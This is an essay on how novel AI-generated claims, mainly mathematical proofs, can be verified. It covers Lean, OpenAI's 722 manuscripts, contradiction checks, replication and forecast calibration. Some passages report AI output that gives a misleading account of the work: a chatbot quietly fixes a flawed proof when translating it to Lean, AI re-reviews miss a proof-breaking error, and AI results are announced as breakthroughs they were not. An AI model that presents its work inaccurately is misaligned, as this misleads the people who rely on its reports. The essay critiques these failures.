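On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, researchers had long assumed the hypothesis was true. If the disproof is correct, checking the result against their papers would wrongly count against it.

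"Not covered" doesn't prove that a claim is new, either. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems listed on a website about the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on that site means only that Thomas Bloom, who runs it, doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions that Bloom had missed.

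### Can a model know more than the people it learned from?

It may seem that a model trained to imitate human answers can't do better than humans. The economist Tom Cunningham disagrees. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023), he describes five ways it could happen:

- **Noise.** People give varying answers, and a model that gives the average answer avoids much of the error, as a crowd forecast does.
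- **Specialization.** People mostly write about what they know, so a model can answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist.
- **Interpolation.** A model can combine what different people know to answer a question that none of them could.
- **Priors.** A model may start with different assumptions about which patterns are likely, and so find one that people have missed.
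- **Tacit knowledge.** People can often recognize a good answer that they couldn't have produced. In one experiment, a model trained on people's ratings of summaries wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time.

The first two are enough for a model to beat any single person over a wide range of questions, but it would need one of the other three to answer a particular question better than everybody.

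Cunningham's example of different priors applies to the Mars case. Suppose developers had trained a model on everything written by 1600, including Brahe's records. If someone asked it where Mars would be next June, it should answer like an astronomer of the time, with a calculation based on circles. If someone gave it the start of an observation log entry, it might predict the true position, because observers would have written that down. Whether the model gave the right position could therefore depend on how the prompt was worded.

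A test scored by human labels would not reveal this ability, because the labels would contain human mistakes. An answer key written by astronomers in 1600, for example, would include their errors. For some tasks, human judgement defines the correct answer. A sentence means what readers take it to mean, so a model can interpret it more accurately than a careless reader can, but not more accurately than readers in general.

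In 2023, Cunningham called the evidence for superhuman answers unclear. There is now better evidence from mathematics, but it doesn't cleanly test his argument because developers now also train models by rewarding answers that a program can verify.

### What a formal proof proves

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. It can do this even if the theorem is new and nobody understands the proof.

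On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines. A day later, volunteers certified it in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had to establish four things:

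1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann Hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people tried it.
3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written in different languages, accepted it.

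Computers can do most of this, but the first step requires somebody to read and understand the statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted he was presenting the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it.

The first step, translating a theorem into a formal language, often goes wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how people translated the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean and reviewed the results. Language models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11 of them. In seven other cases, the translation was faithful, but the paper had left out an assumption that the theorem needed.

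A correct Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the mistake and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the code might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

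Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one place, the paper states a bound that uses four extra derivatives, while the Lean code proves a weaker bound that uses five. They conclude that the Lean code doesn't confirm the paper's proof, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

Finally, Lean can check a proof, but not whether a company exaggerates what it has proved. In October OpenAI said it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists, and called this part of a famous prize problem. In the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that the problem's official description excludes the weak kind of existence that the Lean code establishes. Woit is a harsh critic of such announcements, but readers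 can check the official description themselves.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which form 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, citing the repository, that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization.

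Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 families about prominent problems. A first count found a Lean proof of all or part of the main result in 19 of them. Some examples, as of 11 October:

| Claim | What it concerns | Lean proof? |
|---|---|---|
| The irrationality exponent of π is 2 | How closely fractions can approximate π | Yes |
| Unique Games Conjecture | How hard it is to solve certain puzzles even approximately | Yes |
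| The exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4 | How fast computers can multiply large tables of numbers | Yes |
| Mahler conjectures | How small the volumes of a convex shape and its dual can be when multiplied | Symmetric case only |
| Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is undecidable | Whether a program can always tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions | No |
| Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties | Which features of certain shapes come from polynomial equations | No |
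| Kakeya sets in four dimensions have dimension 4 | How small a set can be if it contains a needle in every direction | No |

Xie used an AI system to read the manuscripts and did not run the Lean code, so "yes" means only that the repository contained a formalization. Aryal compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's library to study their structure. Compiling shows that Lean accepts the code, but not that the code's statements match the manuscripts.

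OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error, and the other two relied on the same faulty construction. The company also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's own audit with finding the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but the true share with errors is probably higher because few people have read most of the manuscripts closely.

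*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify later found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions survived revision. It isn't clear how many of the eleven are among the 722, although one concerns the Kakeya problem in four dimensions.

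Human checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the Hodge proof was still unchecked. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the proof had simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood it. His work may have to change if the proof is wrong.

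Readers could also easily have thought that mathematicians had confirmed the results when they had only given advice. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) explains that the group advised on how to publish them and did not endorse the proofs.

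Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain serious errors. His estimate seems reasonable for the manuscripts without Lean proofs. For those with Lean proofs, the remaining work is mostly to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim.

### Looking for contradictions in a model's answers

Most claims can't be written in Lean. In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed asking a model related questions and checking its answers for contradictions, which requires neither a formal proof nor a known answer. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that regulators will approve a drug by 2028 and a 50% chance that they will approve it by 2030. We can tell years before the outcome that at least one forecast is wrong, because any drug approved by 2028 is also approved by 2030.

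Passing this check proves little, as with the search for contradictions inside Wikipedia. A model that answers 50% to both questions passes, however bad its forecasts are.

Newer tools look for contradictions within a scientific paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes one that extracts a paper's mathematical statements and tests the derivations mechanically. A derivation can be consistent but start from a wrong equation, so the tool sends the starting equation to a separate audit based on existing knowledge. If that equation is the new claim, the audit has no existing source that contains it.

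Asking a model to check again is even weaker. In a case from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors. OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof. This single case doesn't show how often OSVerify itself misses errors.

### Measuring and waiting

If a new claim is about the physical world, someone can test it by measurement. Measurements can refute a theory that every book accepts, as Brahe's did, but they often fit several other theories. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus has a full set of phases, like the Moon. This ruled out Ptolemy's ancient system, but it fitted both Copernicus's system and Brahe's, in which the Sun circles the Earth. Newton provided stronger grounds for choosing between them in the 1680s, when he showed that a single force could account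 for Kepler's laws.

Replication can test claims that a proof checker can't. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one AI agent. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm a theorem but not how the model found it. Engadget reports that Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat OpenAI's claim as unverified until the company releases the model and others can repeat the results.

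We can check a claim about the future by waiting to see whether it comes true. Kepler predicted that Mercury would pass in front of the Sun on 7 November 1631. He died in 1630, but Pierre Gassendi watched it from Paris on the predicted day. A precise prediction like this is a severe test because a bad theory would probably fail it.

A probability is harder to test. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to each of ten unrelated events, when events like these happen 80% of the time. The chance that nine or more of them happen, making the model look accurate, is still 38%. With 100 such events, the chance of 90 or more is below 1%. So we need many resolved forecasts to judge a forecaster, and even a long record doesn't show whether the next claim is correct. Outcomes also come too late to help with decisions we have to make today.

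### Cunningham's checklist

In December 2025 Cunningham predicted that people would start to publish documents with a checklist of what language models had verified (*LLM verification*, 2025). His example has a column each for Claude, Gemini and GPT, and four rows: the factual claims are accurate, the document is logically consistent, its central idea is novel, and the writing is readable. Mathematicians already do something like this with Lean, and programmers do it with automated tests. He expects other fields to follow as models become better at checking.

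Such a checklist would catch many ordinary mistakes but leave the most important claim in an original document largely unverified. The models can compare background facts with sources, but not the new finding. The consistency box can't show that the starting assumptions are true. The models can search for earlier work to check novelty, but finding none may only mean that they missed it. Lean can't establish novelty either. OpenAI supplied a Lean certificate with each result in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, yet experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

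Readers also can't use the checklist to determine whether an experiment took place. A paper with invented data could be consistent, novel and readable, and cite all its background correctly. Ticks from three models would add little to a tick from one if all three tend to miss the same errors.

Cunningham recognizes part of this problem. He distinguishes between properties that people can judge from the work itself and those that depend on the outside world, and he thinks an author's reputation will matter more for the second kind. He also argues that better verification would let an unknown author's breakthrough stand on its own. The mathematics of 2026 supports him where a formal proof exists, since the volunteers who certified the Riemann proof didn't need to trust Alpöge. Without a formal proof, reputation still seems to decide whose work gets read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University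 said he would probably have deleted some of OpenAI's manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

A more useful checklist would give the evidence for each tick. "Lean accepts the proof, and two number theorists confirmed that the formal statement matches the theorem" is much more informative than "logically consistent". For an experiment, the equivalent might be "a second laboratory repeated the measurement", but that box would have to be left empty for most new papers.
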